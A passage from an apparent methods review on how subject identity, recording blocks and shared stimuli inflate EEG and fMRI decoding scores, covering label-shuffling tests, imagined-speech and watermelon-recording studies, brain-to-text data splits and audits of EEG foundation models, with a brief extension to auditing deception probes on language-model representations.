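| Standard or deviant tone | 50 | varying | 65.3 | 64.4 |
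| Parkinson's or healthy | 50 | fixed | 98.4 | 67.7 |

The 149 people are the same ones as in Aggul's Parkinson's data, so the two results confirm the finding across models but not across groups of patients.

The last two rows are the most informative because they use the same people, recordings and network. Moving to new people lowered the score by less than one point when the network classified tones and by more than 30 when it classified diagnoses. Ordinary differences between people affect both tasks, so Wang and colleagues attribute the much larger drop for diagnoses to the identity shortcut.

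The gap could also come from underfitting, an objection Little and colleagues raised against Saeb. The network trained on 60% of the 50 people, so it had thousands of tones but only 30 independent examples of whether a person has Parkinson's disease.

Wang and colleagues showed that the network could have used this shortcut. When they trained it to identify a person from among 50, it scored 98.6, slightly higher than its score on the two-way diagnosis. This is consistent with the network identifying people in both cases. To test that further, they had to remove the disease information and check whether the score stayed high, as they did in the label-shuffling test described below.

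### Imagined speech and heard vowels

Imagined speech is the clearest case of a score that falls to chance with no identity shortcut involved. This research aims for a device that would let paralysed people communicate by imagining words, ideally without calibration for each user. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, tested three public datasets, using signal strength in six frequency bands. For the within-person scores, they trained on some of a person's trials and tested on a held-out session or block of trials from the same person.

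| Dataset | People | Within a person | New people | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition data, five phrases | 15 | 31.5% | 20.6% | 20% |
| Inner speech, four Spanish words | 10 | 27.9% | 25.9% | 25% |
| KaraOne, four words | 14 | 25.8% | 26.4% | 25% |

In the competition data, the decoder beat chance for all 15 people when it had trained on their own trials, but it fell to chance on new people. Everyone imagined each phrase equally often, so knowing who the person was could not reveal the phrase. A drop to chance is therefore not proof of an identity shortcut, since one could not have caused the drop here.

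Pooling 14 people for training might blur a pattern that some of them share. Adeika and Osuagwu therefore trained a decoder on each person and tested it on every other person in the same dataset, for 482 ordered pairs. No pair's accuracy was significantly above chance after correction for the number of tests, and the average for each dataset was within 0.6 percentage points of chance. In the competition data, decoders trained on the people whose own trials were easiest to decode did not work better on others (the rank correlation was 0.07). Adeika and Osuagwu also compared how far apart the words lay in each person's data, without using a classifier, and found no more similarity between people than with shuffled labels.

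Even the within-person score may not reflect imagined speech. It rose with frequency and was highest in the bands where muscle activity is strongest, so Adeika and Osuagwu do not treat it as evidence of speech content.

A result like this rules out only effects that the method could have detected. A companion paper, *How large an effect would we have seen?* (2026), added artificial signals to the same recordings. In the Spanish-word data, the decoder could detect a drop of about half a microvolt in the brain's slower rhythms. It could not tell apart words that differed only in the timing of a rhythm, however strong the added signal, so people may share a timing pattern that the decoder missed.

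One contrast, between imagining a word and resting, did carry over to new people. On KaraOne, a decoder distinguished the two with 98% accuracy, but most of that accuracy came from channels that did not record the brain. Accuracy was 61% once those channels were removed and the time between the two periods was shortened. Adeika and Osuagwu then applied the decoder to the two seconds before imagining began, when people were taking in the prompt and getting ready to articulate it. It labelled 66% of those windows as imagining, compared with 61% of the windows in which people were imagining. The decoder had learned to detect some change that follows the prompt and is similar from person to person.

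This makes a more encouraging result from September 2026 harder to interpret. *Decoding Imagined Speech* (Trier, Mao and Puthusserypady, 2026) reanalysed a widely used dataset in which 23 people imagined letters, digits or everyday objects. The original study reported 85.2% accuracy in telling the three categories apart, and Trier and colleagues could not determine how it and later studies had split the data. When they held out whole people, features like the original ones gave 38.0% accuracy and features based on frequency bands gave 49.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

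Much of the frequency-based score may carry over between people. But Trier and colleagues tested the two sets of features against each other, not against shuffled labels. Participants had also just seen each item on a screen, and the experiment did not separate the effects of seeing it and imagining it.

Li and Tao (2026), in *Leakage-Audited Benchmarking Reveals Limited Evidence...*, found little evidence that models could decode heard vowels in people they weren't trained on, although hearing speech might be expected to leave a more consistent trace than imagining it. They used recordings of 16 people who listened to syllables containing one of five vowels. Excluding trials with active magnetic stimulation of the brain or very large voltage swings left 1,094 trials. They tested 13 models, leaving out one person at a time. The best had a balanced accuracy of 21.5%, with an interval of 19.5%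 to 23.5%, where chance is 20%. Two other models had uncorrected p-values below 0.05, but one or two such results are unremarkable among 13 models, and neither was significant after correction.

Li and Tao also tested whether more training data would help. They refitted one of the simpler models on groups of 3 to 15 people, and its average score stayed between 20.6% and 20.9%. That counts against underfitting as the explanation, at least for this model and for studies of this size. However, they tested only on new people, and without a score for each listener's own data, it is impossible to tell whether brain responses to the vowels differ between people or were too faint to decode in anyone.

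### Shuffling labels person by person

For fixed labels, there is a direct way to measure how much of a record-wise score identity could produce. The test that Chaibub Neto and colleagues published in 2019 works as follows:

1. Split the records at random into a training set and a test set, ignoring who they came from. Keep this split throughout.
2. Train the classifier on the true labels and note its test score.
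3. Shuffle the labels between people. Each person gets a single label, which applies to all their records in both sets.
4. Retrain on the shuffled labels, and score the classifier against the shuffled labels in the test set.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, for example 1,000, and take the median score.

After shuffling, the label "patient" is unrelated to the disease. But each person has the same label in training and testing, so a classifier that identifies people will still predict it correctly. Chaibub Neto and colleagues use the median score across shuffles to measure how much identity contributes. The median should be close to chance if there is no identity confounding. Carlson and colleagues ran the equivalent of one round of this test when they gave each mouse a random label, which their network predicted with an AUROC of 0.979.

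The shuffled scores also show whether the classifier learned anything beyond identity. If it did, the score with the true labels should be higher than nearly all of them. The p-value is the proportion of shuffled scores that equal or exceed the true one. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* uses a standard correction that keeps it from ever being exactly zero:

*p* = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the true score) / (1 + number of shuffles)

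Chaibub Neto and colleagues applied the test to voice recordings made by phone from 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 without, with at least 100 recordings from each man. With the diagnoses shuffled, the classifier's AUROCs centred on 0.95. The AUROC for the true diagnoses fell in the middle of that distribution, so the classifier predicted the real diagnoses no better than the shuffled ones.

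In another task from the same study, people tapped on the phone's screen. With 22 people again, the scores for shuffled diagnoses were well above 0.5, so identity mattered here too. But the score for the true diagnoses was in the upper tail of the shuffled scores, so the classifier had also learned something about the disease.

For both tasks, the shuffled scores fell as the number of people grew to 240 for voice and 290 for tapping, just as the gap shrank in Saeb and colleagues' simulation. The number of people may not be the only reason, because the larger groups also included people with as few as 10 recordings each, which gave the classifier less data to recognise them by.

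Wang and colleagues ran the same kind of shuffle on the 50 people in the last two rows of their table. When the training and test data shared people, shuffling the diagnoses lowered the F1 score only from 98.4 to 98.2. On new people, it fell from 67.7 to 49.6, which is chance. So identity alone was enough to produce the near-perfect score. The shuffle does not show how much of the shortfall on new people came from learning the shortcut and how much from having only 30 people to learn from.

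A real disease effect can raise the shuffled scores slightly. In their 2017 preprint, Chaibub Neto and colleagues simulated 20 people who differed only in whether they were ill, and the median shuffled AUROC was 0.55 instead of 0.5. This is probably because, with so few people, any shuffle partly matches the true labels or their opposite, and a classifier that detects the disease can use this match. With 11 patients and 11 healthy people, a classifier that detected the disease perfectly but could not distinguish individuals would average 59% on shuffled labels. The 0.95 for voice is far higher, so it must come mostly from identity.

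The preprint also gives a formal test of whether the median is above chance. The test scrambles the recordings themselves, so that they no longer belong to consistent people, and repeats the whole shuffling procedure after each scramble. The simulations used 1,000 scrambles with 300 shuffles each, which required retraining 300,000 classifiers, so the median is often used without the test.

### Perfect recognition can hide a real signal

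*Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues, 2021) shows the limits of what a failed shuffling test can prove. The study recorded the hand movements of 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic children, matched for age, gender, IQ and height. Each child reached for a bottle 40 times to move it, pour from it or pass it to someone.

A classifier trained to identify the child made no errors. With a record-wise split, a classifier trained on the diagnosis also made none, even with only four children in the training data. When Cavallo and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses child by child, every record-wise score was still above chance, and the perfect score on the true diagnoses was not significantly better than those scores (*p* = 0.17). This test alone therefore gave no evidence that the children's movements carried information about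 autism.

On children left out of training, however, the classifier was 75% accurate, clearly above the roughly 50% it scored with shuffled labels (*p* = 0.01). So the movements did differ between the groups. The record-wise test did not detect this difference because recognising the child already gave almost perfect accuracy, leaving no room for improvement.

When identity alone gives an AUROC of 0.95, the record-wise score provides little evidence about the disease's contribution either way, and the classifier has to be tested on new people. Subtracting the median shuffled score from the total therefore does not isolate the disease's contribution, which could be more than 0.05.

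Cavallo and colleagues also measured how much tuning with the wrong split lowers accuracy. When they tested on new children but chose the classifier's settings by record-wise validation, accuracy fell from 75% to 58%, which they could not distinguish from chance.

Training on more children would probably have raised accuracy on new children, which was at chance with 4 or 10 children in the training data, 61% with 20 and 75% with 39. In this dataset, underfitting lowered the score on new children and the identity shortcut raised the record-wise score.

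Shuffling labels is also useful when whole people are held out, because it shows how far a score can differ from chance by luck. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) did this for a probe on one foundation model's representations, averaged over each person's recording. The probe scored 0.860 when distinguishing Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, while shuffled labels averaged 0.507 with a standard deviation of 0.114. It scored 0.670 when distinguishing Alzheimer's from frontotemporal dementia, but the shuffled scores varied so much that about one in ten was at least as high.

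### Labels that vary within a person

The test that Chaibub Neto and colleagues published works only when each person has a single label. Someone recorded both at rest and doing arithmetic has no single label to pass to another person. They suggest that restricted shuffles, which move labels only within certain limits, might handle such cases, but leave this to later work.

The simplest alternative is to shuffle the labels of individual windows. Wang and colleagues did this for the tones, and the score fell to chance even when the training and test data shared people. This confirms the network needed real information about the tones. But the shuffling also destroys any pattern specific to one person, so it cannot show whether the network had learned a general response to the tones or 50 person-specific ones.

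Scores from labels shuffled within a person can also be slightly too low. Adeika and Osuagwu found an average of 19.7% where chance was 20%. Each person has a fixed number of trials of each phrase, so labels that are too common in one part of the training data tend to be too rare in the matching test data. The classifier then learns a pattern that tends not to hold in the test data. The difference is small, but it makes scores from the true labels look better than they should. Adeika and Osuagwu relied on other tests to decide whether a score was above chance.

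A shuffle can also move labels in blocks larger than a window but smaller than one person's full data. *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?* (2026) does this for recordings of people watching emotional videos. Each block is one person's data for one video, which all shares one label. The study treats the effect that remains after shuffling as bias from the procedure and subtracts it from the real result. The choice of block determines which shortcuts the shuffle can measure, because it can only reveal those it leaves intact.

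### Shuffling labels between datasets

The label-shuffling test does not require the sources to be people. None of these teams tried it with datasets, so how it would work there is an inference from the method.

Suppose a researcher has ten equally large collections of text, five entirely deceptive and five entirely honest, and trains a probe on a language model's frozen representations. The researcher would split the examples at random, shuffle the labels "deceptive" and "honest" between whole collections, retrain the probe and score it against the shuffled labels. If the shuffled scores were close to 100%, recognising the collection would be enough to explain the probe's ordinary score. As with the autistic children, the representation might still encode the concept, but the random split could not show whether it does.

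The small number of datasets causes more trouble than it does with people. There are fewer ways to shuffle the labels, and each shuffle resembles the true labels or their opposite more closely. The last column gives the average score on shuffled labels of a probe that detects the concept perfectly and cannot tell one source from another:

| Sources, half in each class | Possible labellings | Score from content alone |
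|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 70% |
| 10 | 252 | 64% |
| 22 | 705,432 | 59% |

With six datasets, an average shuffled score of 70% would therefore not be evidence of a shortcut. It would also be hard to show with this test that a probe had learned more than which dataset each example came from. Swapping the two labels everywhere normally leaves the score unchanged, so at least two of the 20 labellings would tie for the highest score, and the p-value could not go below 0.10.

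Many datasets contain both classes, so it makes no sense to shuffle labels between whole datasets. The researcher could instead choose some datasets at random and swap "deceptive" and "honest" throughout each one. A probe that relied on a single cue shared by all the datasets would do badly after the swap, because the cue would point in opposite directions in the swapped and unswapped datasets. A probe that had learned a separate cue for each dataset could relearn the swapped ones and keep its score. A high score after swapping would therefore mean that the ordinary score doesn't require a concept common to all the datasets.

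Both versions assume that the sources are interchangeable apart from their labels. Chaibub Neto and colleagues make the same assumption about people, and it is more plausible for volunteers matched by age than for datasets. If one team wrote all five deceptive collections from the same template, they would resemble one another for reasons unrelated to deception. The true labels would then be easier to learn than almost any shuffled set, and a probe that had only learned to recognise the template would appear to have learned more than which dataset each example came from.

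## Recording blocks, trials and stimuli as further shortcuts

A label that varies within a person can still be constant within a shorter stretch of the recording. Suppose a volunteer looks at photographs of dogs for 25 seconds and then pianos for 25 seconds. Every window in the first stretch has the label "dog", just as every window from one patient has the same diagnosis. A decoder can predict the class by identifying the stretch, without detecting any response to the photographs.

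Researchers call such a stretch a block, and an experiment that shows all the examples of one class together has a block design. Blocks are easy to recognise because EEG drifts. Schroeder, Fairclough and colleagues (2025) list several causes in *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*. Electrodes shift, nervous participants relax, and people grow drowsy or squint when their eyes tire, which adds muscle activity. Windows recorded close together in time therefore resemble each other more than windows recorded far apart, whatever the person is looking at.

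### Forty kinds of image in forty blocks

The longest dispute over block designs concerns a dataset that Spampinato and colleagues published in 2017. As Abdelmagid, Yusuf and colleagues (2026) describe in *NeuroStream*, six people looked at 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 classes, for half a second each. All 50 photographs of a class appeared in a row, followed by ten seconds of black screen. The original study put windows from every block in both the training and test data, and reported an accuracy of about 83%, where guessing would give 2.5%.

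A team at Purdue University recorded new volunteers to find out what the classifiers had learned. *Confounds in the Data* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2022) gives results for six people who saw the images both in blocks and in random order. The team also relabelled the random-order recordings, replacing each image's class with the number of the block it appeared in, so that the label no longer depended on what the image showed. The table gives the range across the six people for a support vector machine (a standard classifier) on unfiltered signals, and for a convolutional neural network on signals filtered to remove slow drift.

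| Order of images | Label | Support vector machine, unfiltered | Neural network, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | Image class | 99.9–100% | 37.8–70.5% |
| Random | Image class | 2.5–3.6% | 2.1–2.9% |
| Random | Block number | 99.8–100% | 19.2–84.1% |

The last row shows that a classifier can get a near-perfect score by recognising when a window was recorded.

Palazzo and colleagues, a team that includes the makers of the dataset, defended the block design, and *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) summarises their arguments. If drift explained the decoding results, a classifier should assign the EEG from each rest period to the block just before or after it, and Palazzo and colleagues found that it could not. They also argued that rapid random switching tires people and weakens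 their response to each image, so a failure on random-order data might be weak evidence against the block design. Finally, they argued that drift is strong only at low frequencies, where a filter can remove it.

The filtering argument fits the evidence worst. Ahmed and colleagues say that accuracy on filtered block recordings falls to chance. This is roughly true of some of their classifiers, but the accuracy of the neural network in the table stayed far above chance. The network also predicted block numbers after filtering, so its remaining accuracy on image classes may not come from the images.

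The argument about fatigue is harder to dismiss, because weak responses could explain why no classifier could classify the images when they were shown in random order. The experiment does not show that the brain's response to them is undetectable. But the block-number result means that high accuracy in a block design is not evidence of a response either. The rest-period test is less informative than it looks, because brain activity during a black screen may differ from activity during picture viewing in ways that were absent from the classifier's training data, which covered only viewing.

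Abdelmagid and colleagues reanalysed the original data in September 2026. Their network reached 71% on the usual split, using only frequencies from 55 to 95 Hz. They then relabelled the images with ten broader categories, each spanning several of the original classes, and held out eight of the original classes from training. On those classes, the network did no better than always naming the most common category, even though they had picked the stage of training that scored best on the same test images.

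This removes the block shortcut but makes the task harder, because the network has to recognise a category from kinds of object it never saw in training. It could therefore fail even if the signals contained information about the original 40 classes. Xu and colleagues point out that other image-decoding studies avoid the confound, so the dispute is about what this design can show and does not settle whether EEG can reveal what someone is looking at.

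### When everyone sees the classes in the same order

Holding out whole blocks may not solve the problem. Ahmed and colleagues recorded five of their volunteers in two runs that presented the classes in the same order. They trained on one run and tested on the other, so no test window shared a block with a training window. On unfiltered signals, the best classifier's accuracy ranged from near chance for one volunteer to 42.3% for another.

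One volunteer also completed a third run with the classes in a different order. A nearest-neighbour classifier scored 32.9% between the two runs that shared an order, but only 6.7% and 6.3% between those runs and the third. The order would not have mattered so much if the classifier had been recognising the images, so it had apparently learned how the signal changes over the course of a run. Filtering brought all the same-order scores down to 5.3% or less.

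The same shortcut could work across people. If everyone sees dogs in the third minute and pianos in the tenth, a decoder could identify pianos in the held-out person by detecting brain activity typical of the tenth minute. Leave-subject-out validation guards against drift that is peculiar to one person, but not against drift that people share, such as growing drowsiness.

A decoder with no information about the images could still score well above chance by estimating elapsed time. Suppose 40 blocks start 35 seconds apart, in the same order for everyone, and the decoder estimates the elapsed time on a new person with an error whose standard deviation is 100 seconds. If it names the class of the nearest block, it will be right about 16% of the time, more than six times chance.

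In the original dataset, any such effect was small. When Ahmed and colleagues left out one person at a time, eight classifiers scored between 2.5% and 3.8%. Either the six people saw the classes in the same order and drift carried over poorly between them, or they saw different orders and drift could not have helped. Some of these scores were significantly above 2.5%, and if the order was shared, a weak response to the images could not be distinguished from a weak common drift. Giving each person a different random order avoids this ambiguity.

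### Decoding watermelons

In human recordings, drift is mixed with real responses to the stimulus. Xu and colleagues removed the responses by fitting a 64-electrode cap to each of ten watermelons and recording for more than an hour. A watermelon has no neural activity, but the recording still contains electrical noise and drift in the equipment.

They cut these recordings up to match the timetables of three published experiments, on image classes, emotions and attention to one of two talkers, and gave each stretch the label it would have had in that experiment. They did the same with recordings of ten people listening to speech, from the SparrKULee dataset. These recordings contained brain responses, but not to the images, emotional videos or competing talkers in the labels.

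With no information about the class in a window, the only route to the label is through the block:

P(class | window) = Σ P(class | block) × P(block | window), summed over the blocks

When each block has a single class, the first factor is always 0 or 1, and a decoder needs only to recognise the block. Xu and colleagues trained a small neural network on each dataset and compared three ways of splitting it:

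| Labels | Recorded from | Random windows held out | Whole blocks held out | Whole subjects held out | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 image classes | watermelons | 88.8% | – | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| | people | 69.8% | – | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 4 emotions | watermelons | 88.7% | 24.7% | 24.2% | 25% |
| | people | 74.4% | 25.3% | 26.7% | 25% |
| 2 talkers | watermelons | 82.7% | 50.0% | 48.4% | 50% |
| | people | 93.3% | 59.3% | 50.2% | 50% |

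The blanks are there because each image class had only one block, so holding that block out would remove the class from training. The 59.3% is about two standard errors above chance, possibly because drift can outlast a block. Xu and colleagues found long-range correlations in both sets of recordings, and the correlations in the watermelon recordings lasted more than 500 seconds.

Holding out subjects brought every score down to chance, but the network still learned the shortcut, and its accuracy on the training subjects was between 69% and 100%. Xu and colleagues argue that this kind of overfitting, more than differences between brains, explains why many decoders fail on new people. Their data can't establish that, because it contained nothing to learn except the shortcut. If the recordings had contained real responses, a network might have learned both the responses and the shortcut.

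They also trained the network on 34 of the 40 image classes and tested it on windows from the other six. It assigned 79% of the watermelon windows to a class recorded just before or after the true one. When the unseen classes were the first six of the session, it assigned 70% of the windows to the seventh. Each unseen class also formed its own cluster in the network's internal representation. An earlier study had found such clusters for unseen classes in the original human data, where they could be mistaken for evidence that the network had learned something general about images.

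Drift can even make image reconstruction appear to work. Xu and colleagues used the watermelon signals to drive an image generator, and an independent classifier picked the correct class for the generated image out of 50 options 27% of the time, compared with 2% by chance.

### Repeats recorded back to back

The same confound affects studies of mental workload, which compare long stretches of easy and hard tasks. Schroeder and colleagues reanalysed three datasets with 74 people in total. The participants watched a stream of digits or letters and had to spot when one matched the item a set number of steps earlier. A larger number of steps meant a heavier load on memory. Each person did every version of the task several times.

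The most flexible of four classifiers scored 85.2% when the researchers split the two-second windows at random and 69.8% when they held out whole recording periods. The simplest scored 66.0% and 61.7%. A random split can therefore make a flexible classifier look much better than the others when its advantage is mainly in recognising blocks. In the strictest test, which trained only on the first period, the most flexible classifier did worse than a simpler one at telling apart the two hardest versions of the task. The study's largest figure, a rise of up to 30.4 points, is the upper end of a confidence interval for the gap between the random split and this strictest test.

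In one dataset, participants did all three repeats of each version in a row and came back on two later days. Using a single day's data gave scores about ten points higher than using all three days, even with a third as much data and whole repeats held out. The training and test repeats were different blocks, but they were closer in time to each other than to the blocks of the other class. Some of the ten points may reflect the difficulty of decoding across days, after the electrodes have been removed and put back on.

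Schroeder and colleagues also cite an experiment in which White and Power randomly reassigned the class labels of half the blocks, much as others had shuffled labels person by person. Accuracy on randomly split windows did not fall.

### Neither the person nor the sentence

When a decoder outputs text, the stimulus becomes a shortcut too. In *Narratives*, a public collection of functional MRI recordings, 345 people listened to 27 stories, and many heard the same ones. Leaving out a person removes their brain signals from the training data, but the model still trains on the story they heard, paired with someone else's recording.

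Yin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding*, therefore propose that no person or piece of text should appear in both the training and test data. For functional MRI, they hold out whole stories, because each sample covers several consecutive scans and neighbouring samples overlap.

They retrained UniCoRN, a published model that turns the brain signal into a vector, from which a pretrained language model writes the text. The table gives its BLEU-1 scores on *Narratives*, which are roughly the percentage of generated words that also occur in the correct text. The clean test set contains only people and stories absent from training. For the last column, they shuffled the brain signals before giving them to the model.

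| Kept out of training | Usual test set | Clean test set | Usual test set, signals shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (random split) | 50.2 | 17.0 | 48.5 |
| Test people | 49.6 | 18.4 | 47.4 |
| Test stories | 26.4 | 23.3 | 20.2 |
| Both | 22.8 | 21.6 | 18.2 |

Holding out people made almost no difference to the model's inflated score. The model scored nearly as well with shuffled brain signals, so it was mostly reproducing stories it had memorised in training. Holding out stories removed most of the inflation.

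Under the double rule, two models tested on EEG from 12 people reading sentences scored 23.3 and 24.5, compared with 58.1 and 51.2 when only people were held out. The models got few longer phrases right, and none scored above 1.1 out of 100 on BLEU-4, which counts matching four-word sequences. Shuffling the signals lowered BLEU-1 by 4 to 6 points, so the brain signals seem to contribute a little. But if the shuffled inputs were unlike any real recording, that may explain some of the drop.

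The double rule leaves many recordings unused. If everyone hears every story, and the researcher reserves a fifth of the people and a fifth of the stories for testing, 64% of the recordings are available for training and 4% for testing. The other 32% pair a training person with a test story or the reverse, so they cannot be used for either. Yin and colleagues show that some data must be discarded, and they suggest recruiting new people to hear new stories for the test set.

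### Seen trials and shared stories

Shared stimuli do not always matter this much. In auditory attention research, a person listens to two talkers at once and attends to one, and the decoder has to identify which one. A trial is one continuous listening period, usually with a single target and therefore a single label. *CoupleFlow* (Alavi and Williamson, 2026) separately measured how much a decoder gains from training on other windows of the test trial and how much it gains from training on the same story in another trial.

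For the first comparison, they used two of their own earlier decoders on five-second windows:

| Dataset | Decoder | Windows split at random | Whole trials held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven | first | 86.4% | 55.9% |
| | second | 76.1% | 57.5% |
| DTU | first | 83.6% | 56.2% |
| | second | 74.4% | 57.7% |
| NJU | first | 86.0% | 54.5% |
| | second | 70.1% | 50.7% |

The random split inflated accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 points. In the NJU data, Alavi and Williamson found no time at which the EEG lined up with the audio, so the 86.0% accuracy cannot come from the brain following speech.

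Neighbouring windows in this comparison overlapped by half, but the shortcut doesn't depend on overlap. Three recent classifiers from other teams predict whether a listener is attending to the left or the right. Those teams test their classifiers on the last tenth of each trial. Tested this way on one-second windows from a fourth dataset, the classifiers scored 98.5% to 99.4%. They scored between 41% and 47% when both the trials and the stories were new.

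For the second comparison, Alavi and Williamson always held out whole trials and varied only whether the test stories also occurred in training. They retrained four decoders on two datasets, and sharing stories changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +2.0 points. These decoders compare the EEG with the sound of each talker and pick the better match, so remembering a story does not reveal which talker the person attended to. In brain-to-text decoding, by contrast, the story's text is the correct output, so remembering it helps. The harm from sharing a group between training and test data therefore depends on how the model reaches its output as well as on the data.

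They also designed a control that shifts each trial's EEG by at least two seconds relative to the audio, which preserves everything that identifies the trial but breaks the link between sound and response. Their new decoder fell to chance on the shifted recordings. On people and stories absent from its training data, it scored between 66% and 74% on five of six two-talker datasets and at chance on the sixth. The decoder is therefore picking up a real signal, but a much weaker one than suggested by the 95% to 97% accuracy that recent papers report from one second of EEG.

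### Listing the groups in a text collection

None of these experiments involved representations in AI models, but examples of text also belong to several groups. In a collection of deceptive and honest answers, each answer has a topic, a template, an author (a human or a language model), and perhaps a batch or a date. Holding out one kind of group leaves the others in both the training and test data, just as holding out people left the same stories in both.

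A researcher can check each grouping variable before choosing a split. The accuracy available from recognising the group alone is the average, over examples, of max P(class | group), the same quantity as for people. Take an invented collection of 2,000 answers, half of them deceptive:

| Grouping variable | How the classes fall | Accuracy from the group alone |
|---|---|---|
| 20 topics | each half deceptive | 50% |
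| 4 templates | two are 80% deceptive, two are 20% | 80% |
| 2 generating models | one wrote only deceptive answers, one only honest | 100% |

Holding out topics, the natural test of whether a probe generalises, would not rule out either of the stronger shortcuts here. A probe that had learned the two models' writing styles could still score 100% on every new topic. The researcher should also check combinations of variables, because two variables can determine the label together when neither does alone.

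No split can fix the problem in the last row, because holding out one generating model leaves a single class in the training data and the other in the test data. Alavi and Williamson encountered the same problem in the KU Leuven recordings, where holding out a story left each listener with only one attended side in the test data. The remedy, which also settled the block-design question, is to collect new data in which the two variables vary independently, for example by having both models write both kinds of answer.

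Holding out several variables at once quickly shrinks the usable data. If a researcher reserves a fifth of the groups on each of three independent variables, about 51% of the examples remain for training and 0.8% for testing, or 16 test examples from a set of 2,000 answers. It may be better to hold out each variable in turn and report the scores separately, though a probe could then pass every test by using a different shortcut each time.

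The labels supplied with a dataset may not identify all the groups. Alavi and Williamson found that the files' records of which story was playing were incomplete or inconsistent, so they compared the audio itself and linked any two trials that shared a stretch of speech. They then kept linked trials together, including those linked only through a third trial. In one dataset, 1,401 trials contained only four distinct pieces of content. Searching a text collection for near-duplicates and shared phrasing would serve the same purpose, although it would miss groups that share a style but not words.

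## Subject identity inside EEG foundation models

A split determines which shortcuts can raise a score, but it doesn't show what a model's representation contains. This matters for foundation models because their developers train them on data from thousands of people before a researcher chooses a split. In June 2026, Lin and colleagues audited the representations of three EEG foundation models directly. They use the term "the Identity Trap" for the problem that a good leave-subject-out score may reflect personal traits instead of, or as well as, a real marker of the condition.

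### Three models and four small datasets

Lin and colleagues chose LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE, which were all trained to reconstruct hidden parts of EEG recordings. REVE's training data came from 25,000 people in 92 datasets, and CBraMod's came from about 15,000 people at a single clinical source. Each model turns five seconds of EEG into a vector of 200 numbers (LaBraM and CBraMod) or 512 numbers (REVE).

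The datasets differ in whether the label varies within a person and whether earlier research had established an EEG marker that works across people. The table gives balanced accuracies for whole recordings, with no person in both the training and test sets. "Frozen" means that a probe was trained on the model's representation with the model's weights unchanged, "fine-tuned" means that the model's weights were also trained on the task, and the last column is a simple classifier on standard features such as signal strength in each frequency band.

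| Label | People | Type | Accepted marker | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Standard features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or mental arithmetic | 36 | varying | yes | 0.71–0.76 | 0.69–0.73 | 0.85 |
| Dementia or healthy | 65 | fixed | yes | 0.75–0.81 | 0.77–0.80 | 0.59 |
| Rested or sleep-deprived | 36 | varying | no | 0.54–0.56 | 0.48–0.55 | 0.54 |
| Normal or elevated stress | 17 | nearly fixed | no | 0.44–0.50 | 0.43–0.49 | 0.51 |

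Fine-tuning improved the score in only three of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, by at most 3.4 points. Lin and colleagues write that ten of the twelve were within one point of the frozen probe, but only three are that close in their table. There is only one dataset for each combination of properties, so any difference between datasets with and without an accepted marker could be due to peculiarities of these four groups of people.

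### The stress score that disappeared

The bottom row of the table contradicts an earlier result on the same stress data. *From Theory to Application* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported a balanced accuracy of 90.47% after fine-tuning LaBraM. Tzyy-Ping Jung, whose laboratory supplied the data, is an author of both papers.

The earlier team split 82 recordings from 18 students into training, validation and test sets by recording rather than by student. A student in the test set could have several other recordings in the training set. Most students had the same label in all their recordings, so a model that recognised the student would usually have predicted the right label.

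The 90.47% was also the best result from four random splits. The others gave 87.05%, 87.01% and 66.84%. Each test set contained only two recordings of elevated stress, and balanced accuracy gives those two recordings half the weight. If they are equally long, misclassifying all of one recording lowers the score by 25 points.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues also trained a copy of LaBraM from random weights. It reached 53.76%, compared with an average of 81.04% for the pretrained model, and they took this as evidence that pretraining helps a model learn from little data. But pretraining may have helped mainly by making the students easier to recognise. They ruled out a leave-one-out test as too computationally demanding. They report two hours for each training run, so holding out each student once would have taken about 36 hours.

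When Lin and colleagues held out whole people, all three models scored between 0.43 and 0.50. They also used a different version of the data (70 recordings), trained each model with its default settings, and averaged over several random seeds instead of picking the best. The identity shortcut is the most likely reason for most of the 45-point drop, but these other changes may have contributed.

### How much of the representation is the person

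To measure how strongly people differ in a representation, Lin and colleagues split its variance. If *m* is the mean vector over all windows, *m*(*s*) the mean for person *s*, and *n*(*s*) that person's number of windows, then

person share = Σ *n*(*s*) ‖*m*(*s*) − *m*‖² / Σ ‖*x* − *m*‖²

where the first sum runs over people and the second over windows *x*. The label share is the same formula with the two classes in place of the people.

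A large person share means that differences between people are big, but the label can still be readable. In an invented example with two coordinates, Anna's vector is (10, −1) at rest and (10, 1) during arithmetic, and Ben's is (−10, −1) at rest and (−10, 1) during arithmetic. The person share is 100/101, or 99%, and the label share is 1%, yet the second coordinate identifies the state perfectly.

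Some person share arises by chance, because any grouping of random vectors gives groups with slightly different means. For *S* people and *N* windows of random numbers, the expected share is (*S* − 1)/(*N* − 1). The ranges below cover the three models:

| Dataset | Person share, frozen | Random numbers | Ratio | Person share, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 27–30% | 2.05% | 13–15 | 45–60% |
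| Dementia | 46–59% | 0.66% | 70–89 | 79–82% |
| Sleep | 31–39% | 0.83% | 37–47 | 49–51% |
| Stress | 18–21% | 0.29% | 63–71 | 53–81% |

In the audit, person variance was 13 to 89 times the random baseline. This ratio is a poor guide to which dataset has the worst problem, because the baseline shrinks as the number of windows grows. The stress data, for example, has the smallest person share of the four datasets but one of the largest ratios. The baseline also treats windows as independent, although windows from one recording resemble each other because of drift. In the dementia data, each person has only one recording, so the person share includes everything specific to that session.

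Fine-tuning raised the person share in all twelve combinations, by 10 to 63 points. The label share rose by 0.6 to 8.4 points on the two datasets with an accepted marker, but on the other two it fell or barely changed. Lin and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning amplifies whichever directions are already large, so it strengthens identity everywhere but strengthens the label only where the representation already has a usable label direction.

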